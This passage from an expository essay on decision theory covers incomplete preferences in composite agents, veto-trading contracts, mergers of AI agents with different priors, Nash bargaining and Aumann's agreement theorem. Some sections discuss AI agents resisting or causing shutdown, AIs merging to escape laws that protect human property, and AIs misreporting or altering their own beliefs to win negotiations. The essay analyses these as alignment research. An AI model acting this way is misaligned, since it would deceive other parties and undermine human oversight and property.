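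The construction shows that one reasoner's precise probabilities can come from a market whose participants follow very different strategies. It is weaker evidence about groups like Ravi and Greta, because the traders are programs for making profits and needn't have beliefs or goals that the reasoner has to respect. The reasoner's algorithm also has to publish a price for each sentence, which gives the reasoner a single probability from the first day without any negotiation among the traders.

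### What the members need

Members can reach a shared price only on events they can later check. Ravi and Greta can settle a bet on the next ball within seconds. A bet on whether fish feel pain, or on what will happen long after both are dead, might never be settled, so neither would have much reason to make it. So they could agree on a price for red balls and still have incomplete preferences about fishing.

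They also need to be willing to lose almost everything and able to make each other pay. Greta has £1.22 left after two red balls, which she thought had a 1% chance of happening. Suppose they don't trust each other with more than £10, so they limit their stakes to that. Ravi will then have £60 if the ball is red and £40 if it is green, and Greta the reverse. Most of their disagreement would remain, because he would still pay up to 86p for another small ticket (down from 90p) and she would sell one for anything above 14p (up from 10p).

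Some groups might choose such limits deliberately. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, prove that if two members disagree, a division that is Pareto-optimal by their own beliefs can't be Pareto-optimal under any single true distribution, unless one of them gets nothing. They study borrowing limits and other restrictions that might protect people from ruin. The duel raised the same question of whether to welcome such bets. A group that restricts them keeps more of its imprecision.

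The Kelly price also assumes that members take the price as given and don't use it to infer what others know. The first assumption is reasonable in a large market but not for a pair, since Ravi and Greta could trade a single ticket at any price from 10p to 90p. The second is doubtful when members respect each other's judgement. Ravi might wonder why Greta is so keen to sell, and if he gave her opinion enough weight, he would no longer want to bet.

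Finally, the members need separate stakes. Amy and Bob share their money, so neither can gain or lose any by betting against the other. Two parts of one mind that care about the same outcomes are in the same position. Such members would have to trade something other than money, such as influence over what the composite agent does next.

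## Will subagents contract their way out of incomplete preferences?

If each member of a composite agent can block any change, members can trade vetoes. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued both for and against the claim that such trades would make a group's preferences complete.

### A committee with vetoes

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth 2019) describes a two-member committee that owns one pizza and trades it only if neither member objects. One member always wants pepperoni on it, and the other always wants mushrooms. The committee will trade a plain cheese pizza for one with either topping, and either of those for one with both. But it won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom pizza or the reverse, so its preferences are incomplete.

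Nobody can exploit this committee through a cycle of trades. Every trade it accepts leaves each member at least as well off, so no series of trades can leave any member worse off than at the start. An agent with cyclic preferences might pay a little for each trade and end up with the pizza it began with. Wentworth argues that if there are finitely many options, any set of preferences without such cycles matches those of some committee of this kind.

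He applies the idea to markets, whose traders never spontaneously decide to redistribute their wealth, so a market can't prefer one distribution of wealth to another. He also suggests that people often choose like committees. His argument leaves out uncertainty, but he conjectures that a committee of Bayesians would play the same role when outcomes are uncertain.

### Trading vetoes

Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and Lorell argue that a committee with vetoes has a reason to complete its preferences, because it can't lose by accepting trades but can miss gains by refusing them. They credit the counterargument to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote up an earlier conversation with Wentworth in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023).

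In their example, John and David have to share a pizza and assign these utilities to the toppings:

| | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Suppose John and David have a mushroom pizza, and someone offers to swap it for anchovy and then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap, and David would have vetoed the second. So they can't get pepperoni this way, although both prefer it to mushroom.

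John and David could sign a contract before any offers arrive, in which John gives up his veto on exchanging mushroom for anchovy and David gives up his on exchanging anchovy for pepperoni. The pair would then rank all five toppings, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

This contract could be bad for David if offers to exchange anchovy for pepperoni were much more common than offers to exchange mushroom for anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomise. When the two sign, a chance device decides whether each gives up his veto, with the odds set so that their overall chance of ending up with anchovy stays the same.

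To check this, suppose John and David start with cheese and receive three offers, each equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy or sausage. The table shows their chances of ending up with each topping, in 64ths.

| Who gives up his veto | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 9 | 14 | 37 |
| John only | 1 | 13 | 13 | 37 |
| David only | 4 | 4 | 19 | 37 |
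| Both | 1 | 7 | 19 | 37 |
| John for certain, David with a 2/3 chance | 1 | 9 | 17 | 37 |

The contract in the last row leaves the chance of anchovy at 9/64 and moves 3/64 of probability from mushroom to pepperoni, so John and David each gain 3/64 of a unit of utility. If both gave up their vetoes for certain, John would gain 7/64 and David only 1/64.

### The general claim

Wentworth and Lorell call an agent's preferences *strongly incomplete* if it prefers some option B to another option A but can't rank a third option C against either. This is the usual test for telling incompleteness from indifference. They claim that, in every such case, some randomised contract moves probability from A to B without changing the chance of C. They argue that the chance of C rises continuously as one member becomes more likely to give up his veto and falls continuously as the other does, so the two effects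 can cancel.

If preferences have gaps but aren't strongly incomplete, we can treat the unranked options as ties and describe the preferences with a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that members will keep signing contracts until a utility function describes the group.

Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive sketch and hope someone else will make it rigorous. One difficulty is that having pepperoni more often may affect which later trades the pair accepts. They expect such effects to be good in general if each member values a pizza partly for what he could later trade it for. But those values change as time runs out or as the members learn more about the offers, so the contract would have to specify a whole policy. If there are many gaps, the members also have to agree on how to fill them, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that bargaining could break down.

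John and David also plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they use their vetoes. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this is odd, but suggest it could still describe a short-sighted agent whose preferences come from a designer, evolution or machine learning.

Even if the argument works, a complete ranking of five toppings doesn't make the pair a single Bayesian, because it doesn't determine which gambles between toppings they would accept or what probabilities they would use.

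### Comparing whole plans

Wentworth and Lorell wrote their post partly in response to the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who wants to build AI agents that have no preference about when humans shut them down. Such an agent would have no reason to spend resources preventing or causing its own shutdown. This plan will probably fail if agents tend to fill the gaps in their preferences.

Thornley replies that the argument covers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, in which an agent compares each offer with what it has now. He suggests that the agent instead compare whole sequences of trades and reject any sequence if another available one ends in an outcome that is at least as good by every member's utility function and better by at least one. The agent then chooses freely among the remaining sequences.

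If John and David know that they will be offered anchovy and then pepperoni, this rule requires them to trade their mushroom pizza for the anchovy, which they can then keep or exchange for pepperoni. They avoid the bad outcome without ranking anchovy against pepperoni.

But if the members have their own interests, following this rule already requires something like a contract. John prefers mushroom to anchovy, so he will allow the first trade only if he trusts David to allow the second, but the rule lets the pair stop at anchovy. The rule therefore suits a single agent with incomplete preferences better than two people who can each veto a trade.

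Wentworth objected that agents usually don't know which trades will be available. Thornley answered that an agent can treat each plan as a gamble. Suppose that if John and David accept the anchovy, there is a chance $r$ that someone will offer them pepperoni. If they plan to accept the anchovy, and the pepperoni if it is offered, John's expected utility is $1 + 2r$ and David's is $3 - r$. If they keep the mushroom pizza, John gets 2 and David gets 1. The rule excludes keeping the mushroom pizza if $r$ is at least 1/2. If $r$ is lower, they may keep it, because John expects every alternative to be worse.

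Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves a general result for a similar rule. The agent drops any currently acceptable plan that it previously ranked below another currently acceptable plan. An agent that follows this rule never has to accept a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain, even if it is uncertain what will happen. The proof assumes that the agent has exact probabilities, so it covers gaps in the agent's values but not groups whose members hold different priors.

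Wentworth questioned whether the gaps in an agent's preferences would still matter in practice. He argued that once the agent has chosen a plan, it acts as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Petersen replied that the agent might choose differently if it faced the same decision again. He compared the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. When the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we can't infer that it prefers hay.

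Critch's theorem supports part of Wentworth's point, because any Pareto-optimal plan maximises some weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. Someone who watched John and David carry out one such plan could always describe them as having complete preferences. Their incomplete preferences would show only across separate decisions, if no single set of weights fit all their choices.

Petersen also considers agents that discover new options along the way. Such an agent may have to reject one of two options it can't rank against each other, because it remembers giving up something better than the rejected one. Petersen shows that this effect is limited if we can sort the options into classes, where the agent can rank any two options from the same class but no two from different classes. At least one option from each class then always remains open. Mushroom and pepperoni would form one class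 and anchovy another, so the agent could still choose either pepperoni or anchovy. But sausage fits in neither class, because both members rank it above everything else. This particular limit therefore doesn't apply to groups that agree on a best outcome but disagree about others.

Thornley raises another problem for Wentworth and Lorell. An agent that plans ahead can avoid the loss without completing its preferences, and one that doesn't plan ahead won't notice the loss, so neither has a reason to change. A designer who plans ahead might want to fill the gaps in a short-sighted agent's preferences, but might also want to keep them for safety. However, Thornley concedes that an agent that loses nothing by keeping a gap may also lose nothing by filling it, so his argument doesn't give the agent a reason to keep the gap.

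*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) also argues that agents can avoid exploitation without complete preferences if they take their earlier choices into account. It suggests people should instead debate which kinds of AI agents are easier to train and which ones companies will want to deploy.

### Contracts that nobody signs

Members who would gain from a contract may still not sign one. In the example, each member gained 3/64, less than 5% of the difference between a mushroom pizza and a pepperoni one. If writing and enforcing the contract were more trouble than this gain is worth, they would keep their vetoes. Enforcement matters because John will want his veto back when someone offers them anchovy.

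Wentworth and Lorell suggest testing the argument against markets. Most economists think real markets generally don't behave like a single utility maximiser. If the argument is right, someone could profit by arranging the missing contracts and taking a share of the gains. Perhaps nobody has thought of these contracts yet, but they may also cost more than they are worth.

Private information can also prevent agreement. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that a perfectly rational buyer and seller can miss worthwhile trades when each knows only their own value for a good and neither can be sure that a trade would benefit both. Without an outside subsidy, no voluntary procedure can guarantee that they trade whenever the buyer values the good more than the seller does. If each value is equally likely to be anywhere from £0 to £1, the best procedure lets them trade only when the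 buyer's value is at least 25p higher, so they lose about 16% of the possible gains.

David would face this problem if he tried to buy John's veto, since John could exaggerate how much he dislikes anchovy. The randomised contract largely avoids it. If the chance of anchovy doesn't change, both benefit from getting pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, however strongly they feel about anchovy. But to set the odds, they have to agree on which offers are likely. If John has been talking to the pizza shop, David has reason to distrust any odds John proposes.

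### When John and David expect different offers

Wentworth and Lorell assume that the members have the same beliefs about future offers. They note that if the members' beliefs differ, there might be no contract that both members want, though bets or insurance might help.

A simpler version of the example shows how this can happen. Tonight John and David will get either a mushroom pizza that they can exchange for anchovy (the anchovy offer) or an anchovy pizza that they can exchange for pepperoni (the pepperoni offer). If they have given up their vetoes, John loses 1 and David gains 2 from the anchovy offer, while John gains 2 and David loses 1 from the pepperoni offer. The table shows what each expects to gain if both give up their vetoes for certain.

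| John's probability of the anchovy offer | David's probability of the anchovy offer | John's expected gain | David's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

In the last row, each thinks the offer he dislikes is the likely one, so both refuse to sign. Randomising doesn't help. Suppose John gives up his veto with probability $a$ and David with probability $b$. John gains only if $0.4b > 0.8a$, which requires $b > 2a$, and David gains only if $0.4a > 0.8b$, which requires $a > 2b$. With these utilities, a contract that both want exists only if John's odds for the anchovy offer are less than four times David's, and here they are sixteen times David's.

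Disagreement can also make a contract look better than it is. In the second row, each subagent expects to gain 1.4, but their actual gains will add up to 1 whichever offer comes. Much of the expected gain comes from an implicit bet on which offer will come. But both would still expect to gain if they thought the offers equally likely, so the contract isn't purely a bet.

Side payments can get the pessimists in the last row to give up their vetoes. Suppose each has some money of his own and values £1 at one unit of utility. They agree that David will pay John £1.50 if the anchovy offer comes, and John will pay David the same if the pepperoni offer comes. Each then gains 0.5 in either case, so they no longer need to agree about the odds. Both would like larger payments, since each thinks he will probably be the one who gets paid. But if they own nothing except tonight's pizza, they can't make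 such payments, and both will keep their vetoes.

Contracts that depend on events may also give the pair complete preferences without giving it a single prior, as with the cake-dividing robot. If John is 90% sure tomorrow will be dry and David is 90% sure it will rain, they could agree to have pepperoni if it's dry and anchovy if it rains. Both prefer this to tossing a coin, and the pair can now rank the two toppings in any weather.

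## What successor would AI agents with different beliefs agree to build?

Unlike John and David, two AI agents might build a third agent together and let it replace them both. Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, an online post by a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, compared this with the choice companies face between trading and merging. Companies that trade have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each has private information. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the merged company must make sure its managers act in its owners' interests. Dai argued that AIs could avoid that problem too. They would design a successor to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, check the design while building it, and then give it everything they own. He thought that a whole society of AIs might merge into one this way.

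According to a note at the end of the post, the successor would be a Bayesian that averages both the AIs' priors and their utilities. This kind of compromise fails for Dick and Jane, and Dai found a similar problem less than two months later.

### The safe

In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), Dai imagines two AIs, Alpha and Beta, that find an alien safe with a combination lock. Tomorrow they can try combinations at $1 per attempt. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best alternative use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but their priors differ, so they have different combinations in mind.

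If Alpha and Beta stay separate, each will spend a dollar on its own guess and expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A successor with the average of their priors would give each guess a 45% chance, because each AI gives the other's guess no chance. A guess would be worth only 1.35 to the successor, so it would keep both dollars. Alpha and Beta can predict this, so both refuse to merge.

The successor could follow the ex ante utilitarian rule, which judges each AI's interests by that AI's own beliefs. What it would do then depends on who owns the contents of the safe. Dai's figure of 2.7 for each AI makes sense if each owns whatever its own guess wins. Only Alpha then has a stake in Alpha's guess, so the successor uses Alpha's 90% and values the guess at 2.7, which is more than the dollar. The same reasoning applies to Beta's guess, so the successor tries both combinations, whatever positive weights it gives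 the two AIs. Each AI expects as much as it would on its own, and would agree to merge if merging brought it any other saving.

Now suppose that they own the dollars and the contents jointly. Alpha expects to gain 0.7 from trying its own guess alone and to lose 1.3 from trying both. Beta expects the same with the guesses swapped, so each AI would rather try neither combination than both. Even under the ex ante utilitarian rule, the successor would try neither. The example counts against a Bayesian successor only if the AIs have separate stakes.

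Even then, the Bayesian successor has a good reason not to try both combinations, since at most one can be right and trying both uses up dollars worth 4 to win contents worth at most 3. The plan also fails the no-betting test, because each combination would need a probability above 2/3 and both can't be that likely. But nobody can force Alpha and Beta to merge, and the test gives neither of them a reason to accept 2 when it expects 2.7 alone.

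### Paperclips, staples and a coin

Dai's other example concerns values. One AI wants at least 60% of the accessible universe turned into paperclips, and another wants at least 60% turned into staples. Each assigns utility 1 to reaching its goal and 0 to anything else. They can't both succeed, and both fail if they divide the universe equally or fight a war that ruins them.

Suppose a successor would have a 95% chance of reaching the paperclip goal if it tried, or a 94% chance of reaching the staple goal. If it adds the two utility functions with equal weights, it will always make paperclips. The staple AI knows this and refuses to merge. Both AIs might accept a fair coin toss between the goals, but a Bayesian successor can't strictly prefer the toss to both goals. Changing the weights could make the goals tie, but then any small difference in the resources they require would determine which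 one the successor pursues.

One reply is that the AIs can toss the coin before the successor exists. They first transfer their resources to a mechanism they both trust, because the loser would otherwise want to back out. The mechanism then tosses the coin and builds a successor that is an ordinary Bayesian with the winner's utility function.

A successor that adds up the AIs' utilities can give each AI a better chance of achieving its goal than one that tosses a coin to choose between the goals. Suppose one goal will turn out to have a 95% chance of success and the other 75%, and the AIs consider each goal equally likely to be the easier one. The successor that adds up their utilities will pursue the easier goal, which gives each AI a 47.5% chance, compared with 42.5% from a coin toss.

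The coin also doesn't work for the safe. If it selected one AI's prior and utility function, the successor would spend one dollar on the winner's combination and keep the other. The winner would expect this to be worth 2.7 + 2 = 4.7. Each AI has a one-half chance of winning, so before the flip each expects 2.35.

| Arrangement for the safe, with separate winnings | What each AI expects |
|---|---|
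| No merger | 2.7 |
| Successor with the averaged prior | 2 |
| Successor that copies the winner of a coin toss | 2.35 |
| Successor that uses each AI's beliefs for its own stakes | 2.7 |

So AIs with the same beliefs but conflicting values can settle the conflict by flipping a coin and then building a Bayesian successor. AIs whose priors differ and whose stakes are separate do better with a successor that has complete preferences but no single prior.

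### What happens if talks fail

A fair coin suits AIs that are equally strong. Otherwise the terms will depend on what each could get without a deal, as they do for Critch's principals. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls these fallback payoffs the *disagreement point*. The best-known solution, by the mathematician John Nash, chooses the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over that point. Weerahandi and Zidek (1981), in *Multi-Bayesian Statistical Decision Theory*, applied it to Bayesians who calculate their gains with their own priors:

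$$\prod_i \big(E_i[U_i] - d_i\big)$$

Here $d_i$ is what party $i$ expects without a deal.

Suppose a war would give the paperclip AI a 50% chance of success and the staple AI a 20% chance, with a 30% chance of ruining both. If a successor is sure to reach whichever goal it pursues, Nash's bargaining solution is to choose that goal by flipping a biased coin, with a 65% chance of paperclips and a 35% chance of staples. Each AI's chance of success is then 15 percentage points higher than in a war.

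Different beliefs can prevent a deal. If the paperclip AI thinks it has a 70% chance of winning a war, and the staple AI thinks its own chance is 60%, no coin toss, however weighted, can satisfy both. They might still agree to simulate the war and build a successor with the winner's goal, if both trust the simulation. Each would expect to do at least as well as in a real war. Their disagreement would then help them reach a deal, as it did for the owners of the cake-dividing robot.

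Threats complicate the choice of a disagreement point. Suppose the staple AI can commit to a more destructive war, in which it would have a 10% chance of winning and the paperclip AI would have none. If this war becomes the disagreement point, Nash's solution gives the paperclip AI only 45%, less than it could have expected from the original war. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which studies cooperation between agents that don't bargain with each other, shows that threats can make the bargaining outcome worse than a Nash equilibrium, in which each party makes its best response to the others. Weerahandi and Zidek assume there are no threats or bluffs. AIs designing a successor would need some way to enforce a ban on them.

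### Setting the weights

Nash's solution also provides the weights that Critch's theorem leaves open. At the agreement that maximises the product, no small change can increase the sum of the parties' expected utilities when each party has the weight

$$w_i \propto \frac{1}{E_i[U_i] - d_i}$$

Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo (2021), in *Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement*, derive these weights for experts who share a utility function. The result is a Bayesian whose prior is a linear pool of the experts' priors, with the most weight on the expert who expects to gain least. When the parties' utilities differ, the same calculation leads to the ex ante utilitarian rule.

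An AI can't get a better deal under Nash's solution by multiplying its utility function by ten, because this multiplies the product by ten and leaves the best agreement unchanged. For the same reason, the solution ignores how much each party really gains. Weerahandi and Zidek describe two people dividing 100 chips, which one can exchange for $1 each and the other for $99 each. Nash's solution gives each of them 50 chips, although many people would give most of the chips to the person who gets only $1 for each.

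Nash's solution can also require a coin toss. In one of Weerahandi and Zidek's examples, two statisticians want an accurate estimate of the same quantity, but one is confident that it is near 0 and the other that it is near 100. An estimate of 50 would seem useless to both, so they toss a coin between an estimate close to 0 and one close to 100. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) objects to Nash's solution because it can require randomising, which an expected utility maximiser never strictly prefers. The objection is more serious if the AIs build a successor that applies the solution to every new decision than if they use it once, to choose the successor's design.

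### Agreeing before the evidence arrives

Repeated bargaining can also waste information. Two medical experts, Xavier and Yasmin, can illustrate a case that Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo analyse. They have the same goals and must decide whether to keep the current treatment or replace it with X or Y. Switching to the right one would gain 1, and switching to the wrong one would lose 2. Xavier is 90% sure that X is right, and Yasmin is 90% sure that it's Y. They can run a trial that points to the right treatment 80% of the time.

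If they agree beforehand to follow the trial, their expected gain is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, whichever treatment is right. But suppose they wait for the result before negotiating, and it favours X. Yasmin still gives Y a 69% chance of being right, so she vetoes X. Xavier would likewise veto Y if the result favoured Y. Either way, they keep the current treatment and gain nothing, instead of the expected 0.4. Yasmin would accept X only if the trials favouring X outnumbered those favouring Y by at least three.

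This gives AIs with different priors a reason to build a successor early and let it act on new evidence without asking them again. In this example the successor would be a Bayesian, because Xavier and Yasmin want the same thing.

### Honest reports and honest machines

Like Critch's principals, the AIs could gain by exaggerating how well they would do alone. In the original war between the paperclip and staple AIs, the paperclip AI can raise its share from 65% to 70% by convincing the staple AI that its own chance of winning is 60%. An AI can also increase its weight by pretending to expect little from the merger. If both try this, they may wrongly conclude that no deal is possible.

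*Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts* (2026) studies rules for choosing an act from agents' reported beliefs and values, which they might misreport. It considers rules that assign each state of the world to one of the agents. For example, a successor to two AIs could make paperclips if tomorrow is dry and staples if it rains, and reverse this only if both AIs ask it to. Neither AI can gain by misreporting which arrangement it prefers. However, if the agent assigned a state always gets its favourite outcome there, the successor will never choose a compromise that is nobody's favourite, such as sharing a cake. It will also miss some bets that both AIs would want.

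Dai thought that checking the successor would be easier than checking an existing AI, because both parties can watch it being built and needn't trust each other's descriptions of themselves. Later discussions suggested that an AI could show which program it runs in the same way, by agreeing to be replaced by a new copy that both sides had watched being built.

This proves what the AI is now, but not that it hasn't altered itself to get a better deal. An AI might have given itself a stronger preference for war, or a prior that made it sincerely confident of winning. The other side could look for such changes in records of how developers trained it, if reliable records exist. So verification can confirm that the successor follows the agreed rule, but the rule may reflect goals and beliefs that the AIs adopted for the negotiation.

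### Is there anything to merge?

Dai's 2019 *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that AIs able to merge might not need laws to prevent conflict among themselves, so humans couldn't rely on those laws to protect their own property. It also points out that an AI that lets humans shut it down might be unable to merge with one that doesn't. If merging is a large advantage, safe AIs could be outcompeted.

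The argument is weaker if AIs have no separate utility functions to combine. A neural network's goals may be spread through the same machinery as its abilities, and nobody may be able to read them out precisely enough to average them. Its prior may be just as hard to extract, because a network can predict well without containing a list of probabilities that engineers could pool with another network's. Dai suggested in reply that AIs might only have to isolate the relevant parts of their networks, without writing them down as formulas, and that AIs with separable goals might outcompete the others because they could merge. Whether they would outcompete the others depends on how much making goals separable would weaken an AI's other abilities, which nobody knows.

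In 2025 Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed thinking of intelligent agents as coalitions of smaller agents that cooperate while keeping their own interests. He calls this *coalitional agency* and presents it as a rough sketch of a theory. One of his objections to ordinary mergers concerns two agents who each value cake in proportion to how much they get. A successor that adds up their utilities will give all the cake to the one with more weight. If the weights are equal, it won't care how the cake is divided, and if one agent is even slightly easier to supply, the other could get nothing. The agents might prefer a successor designed to keep respecting both of them.

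A critic could point out that any efficient successor maximises some weighted sum of its members' expected utilities, so keeping the members separate inside it seems to add nothing. Ngo answers that efficiency isn't the only concern. A married couple might act more consistently if one partner made every decision and took the other's wishes into account, but the second partner would have little protection if the first later ignored those wishes. Parties who can't verify a fully unified successor may therefore sensibly each keep some power and accept some inconsistency. Such a coalition could have incomplete preferences, but the rules in Ngo's proposal aren't yet precise enough to tell.

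It might also be unstable, because its members could choose a leader by lot and become a single Bayesian. Ngo replies that a random leader would be a very inefficient choice. That is true in the example of the safe, where drawing lots leaves each AI expecting 2.35 instead of 2.7, but not for the paperclip and staple AIs, since no other arrangement would improve both of their chances.

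## When must members who talk to each other come to agree?

Before they bet, sign contracts or merge, members can tell each other what they believe. In most of the examples so far, members had done this and still disagreed. Whether they can still disagree after talking depends on why their probabilities differ. If members start from the same prior and have seen different things, each one's probability is evidence for the others. If their priors differ, talking may not bring them to agree.

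### Common knowledge

An event is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. Two people who see something happen, and see each other there, have common knowledge of it. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have a common prior and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal.

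We can turn a small example of his into a guessing game. Someone hides a coin under one of four cups in a row, each equally likely. Pia and Quentin want to know the probability that the coin is under an end cup, 1 or 4. Pia learns whether it is in the left half or the right half, and Quentin learns only whether it is under cup 4. Each person's information divides the cups into groups, and he or she can't tell apart the cups within a group. Economists call this division an information partition.

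| | Groups of cups | Probability of an end cup |
|---|---|---|
| Pia | 1 and 2; 3 and 4 | 1/2 in either group |
| Quentin | 1, 2 and 3; 4 alone | 1/3 in the first group, 1 in the second |

The coin is under cup 1, so Pia's probability is 1/2 and Quentin's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability, but the probabilities aren't common knowledge, because Quentin can't rule out cup 3. If the coin were there, Pia would think it might be under cup 4, and wouldn't know whether Quentin's probability was 1/3 or 1.

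Now they announce their probabilities in turn.

| Announcement | What both can now rule out |
|---|---|
| Pia: 1/2 | nothing, since she would say this wherever the coin was |
| Quentin: 1/3 | cup 4, since he would have said 1 |
| Pia: 1/2 | cup 3, since she would now have said 0 |
| Quentin: 1/2 | nothing new |

They end with equal probabilities, as the theorem requires. To see why, let $A$ be the event in question and $P$ the smallest event that contains the true state and is common knowledge (cups 1 and 2, by the end). If Pia's probability $q_1$ is common knowledge, she must have that probability in every one of her groups inside $P$. The probability of $A$ given $P$ is an average over those groups, so it is $q_1$ too. The same goes for Quentin's probability $q_2$, and because they share the prior $p$,

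$$q_1 = p(A \mid P) = q_2$$

A similar argument shows that two people with the same prior $P$ cannot have common knowledge that they both expect to make money from a bet with each other. If they did, both would have a positive expected gain given $P$, which is impossible because their gains always add up to zero. So Alice and Bob could knowingly bet on the colour of their cake only because they had different priors. The survey *Agreeing to Disagree* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1997) traces this result to several economists in the early 1980s.

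### Talking until nothing changes

In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved that conversations like Pia and Quentin's always end in agreement if each person's partition has finitely many groups. Each informative announcement rules out at least one possibility, which can happen only finitely many times. Once no announcement is informative, the probabilities are common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

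For any number of rounds, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis can construct a case in which two people repeat the same conflicting probabilities until the last round, when they agree. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they showed that almost any finite exchange of probabilities could come from two rational people with a common prior. The only exception is an exchange in which someone announces 0 or 1 and the other doesn't immediately agree. In one of their dialogues, the speakers say 1/4 four times between them and then both say 3/4. So we can't infer from a transcript of a disagreement that the speakers have different priors.

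The speakers treat each other's opinions as evidence rather than bargaining towards a midpoint. An online review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* describes a coin that is equally likely to be biased 90% towards heads or 90% towards tails. Someone tosses it twice, and two people each see one toss, chosen at random, without knowing whether they saw the same one. Both see heads, so both are 90% sure that the coin favours heads. When the first announces this, the second moves to 94%, because they may have seen different tosses. If they told each other which toss they saw, they would both end at 90% if it was the same toss, or 99% if it wasn't.

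Announcing probabilities can therefore leave evidence unused. In another of the review's examples, two people each roll a fair die in secret and state the probability that their rolls match. Both say 1/6 whatever they rolled, so they agree at once and learn nothing, although sharing their rolls would settle the question. Such cases are rare. If the dice were slightly biased, each number would lead to a slightly different probability, and announcing the probability would reveal the roll.

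Agreeing also doesn't have to bring members closer to the truth. Bonanno and Nehring imagine two scientists who both give a false proposition a probability of 75% and then run different experiments. One moves to 86% and the other to 71%, and after exchanging probabilities they settle on 78%.

### How long it takes

Exact agreement may take many rounds, but approximate agreement is quicker. Suppose that two members with a common prior want to be within $\varepsilon$ of each other, except in cases with a total probability of at most $\delta$. One announces a probability $a$, and the other takes it into account and arrives at $b$. Since $a$ was the first member's best estimate, $b$ must average out to $a$ over all the cases in which the first member would announce $a$. It follows that

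$$E[b^2] = E[a^2] + E[(b-a)^2]$$

If the members would still differ by more than $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at least $\delta$, the last term is at least $\varepsilon^2\delta$. Each further announcement raises the average squared probability by at least that much, and this average can't exceed 1, so they need at most about $1/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ announcements. For example, they need at most about 2,000 announcements to get within 0.1 of each other in 95% of cases.

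In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), Aaronson proved this kind of bound and showed that the messages can be short, totaling on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ bits for a fixed $\delta$. The bound doesn't depend on how much the members know or how complicated their prior is. It is the same for two doctors with a lifetime of experience each as for two people who have each seen a few coin tosses.

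The bound limits the number of messages but not the computation members do between them, which may be the harder part. To use an announcement, a member has to work out everything the speaker might have seen that would lead to it. Aaronson also gives a version for members with limited computing power, but *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) points out that this version assumes they can calculate and sample from the correct posterior distributions. The paper offers protocols that run in polynomial time and make no assumptions about the distribution.

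### Should rational members share a prior?

All these results assume a common prior. John Harsanyi defended this assumption by arguing that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities.

Aumann saw that his theorem could count against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions often still disagree. He didn't find this conclusive, since each may suspect the other of systematic biases in reasoning. He also noted that if people have "innate" differences in their priors, trying to reconcile their probabilities makes little sense.

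Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept personal utilities but not personal probabilities. Savage's theory derives both from an individual's choices, and nobody expects two people with the same information to like the same food. Hanson, in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, replies that probabilities and utilities mean different things. Calling an event unlikely isn't the same as saying that you care less about what happens if it occurs, so we can't assume that probabilities may vary between people as freely as utilities do. Someone who treats probability as a kind of caring would reject this reply.

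Gul raised a different problem, in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998). We can read a model like the one with the cups in two ways. It may describe only what the members believe now, including what they believe about each other's beliefs. The stage at which they had a prior but no information is then a fiction, and it is meaningless to say that they shared a prior at that stage. Or the stage may be real, a reading that Gul calls distinctively non-Bayesian. Pia and Quentin did have a moment before either of them learned anything about the coin. Amy and Bob have been learning about the weather since childhood, and it's hard to say what their beliefs were before that. (Copies of one AI model, the subject of the next section, may have a more definite starting point.)

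Aumann replied in the same year. According to Hanson's summary in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), he argued that rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs, so common knowledge of rationality implies a common prior. But this assumes that information determines what a rational agent should believe, which Morris questions. Bonanno and Nehring (1996) have a better answer to Gul's first reading. They restate the common prior assumption as a condition on members' present beliefs, without referring to an earlier stage. This makes the assumption meaningful, but doesn't show that rational people must satisfy it.

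Some economists defend the assumption on practical grounds. Ziv Hellman, a game theorist, reports the common claim that models with different priors can produce virtually any outcome. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes this. Even if the claim were true, it would only be a reason for economists to prefer simpler models, not for Amy to change her forecast.

### Where a prior comes from

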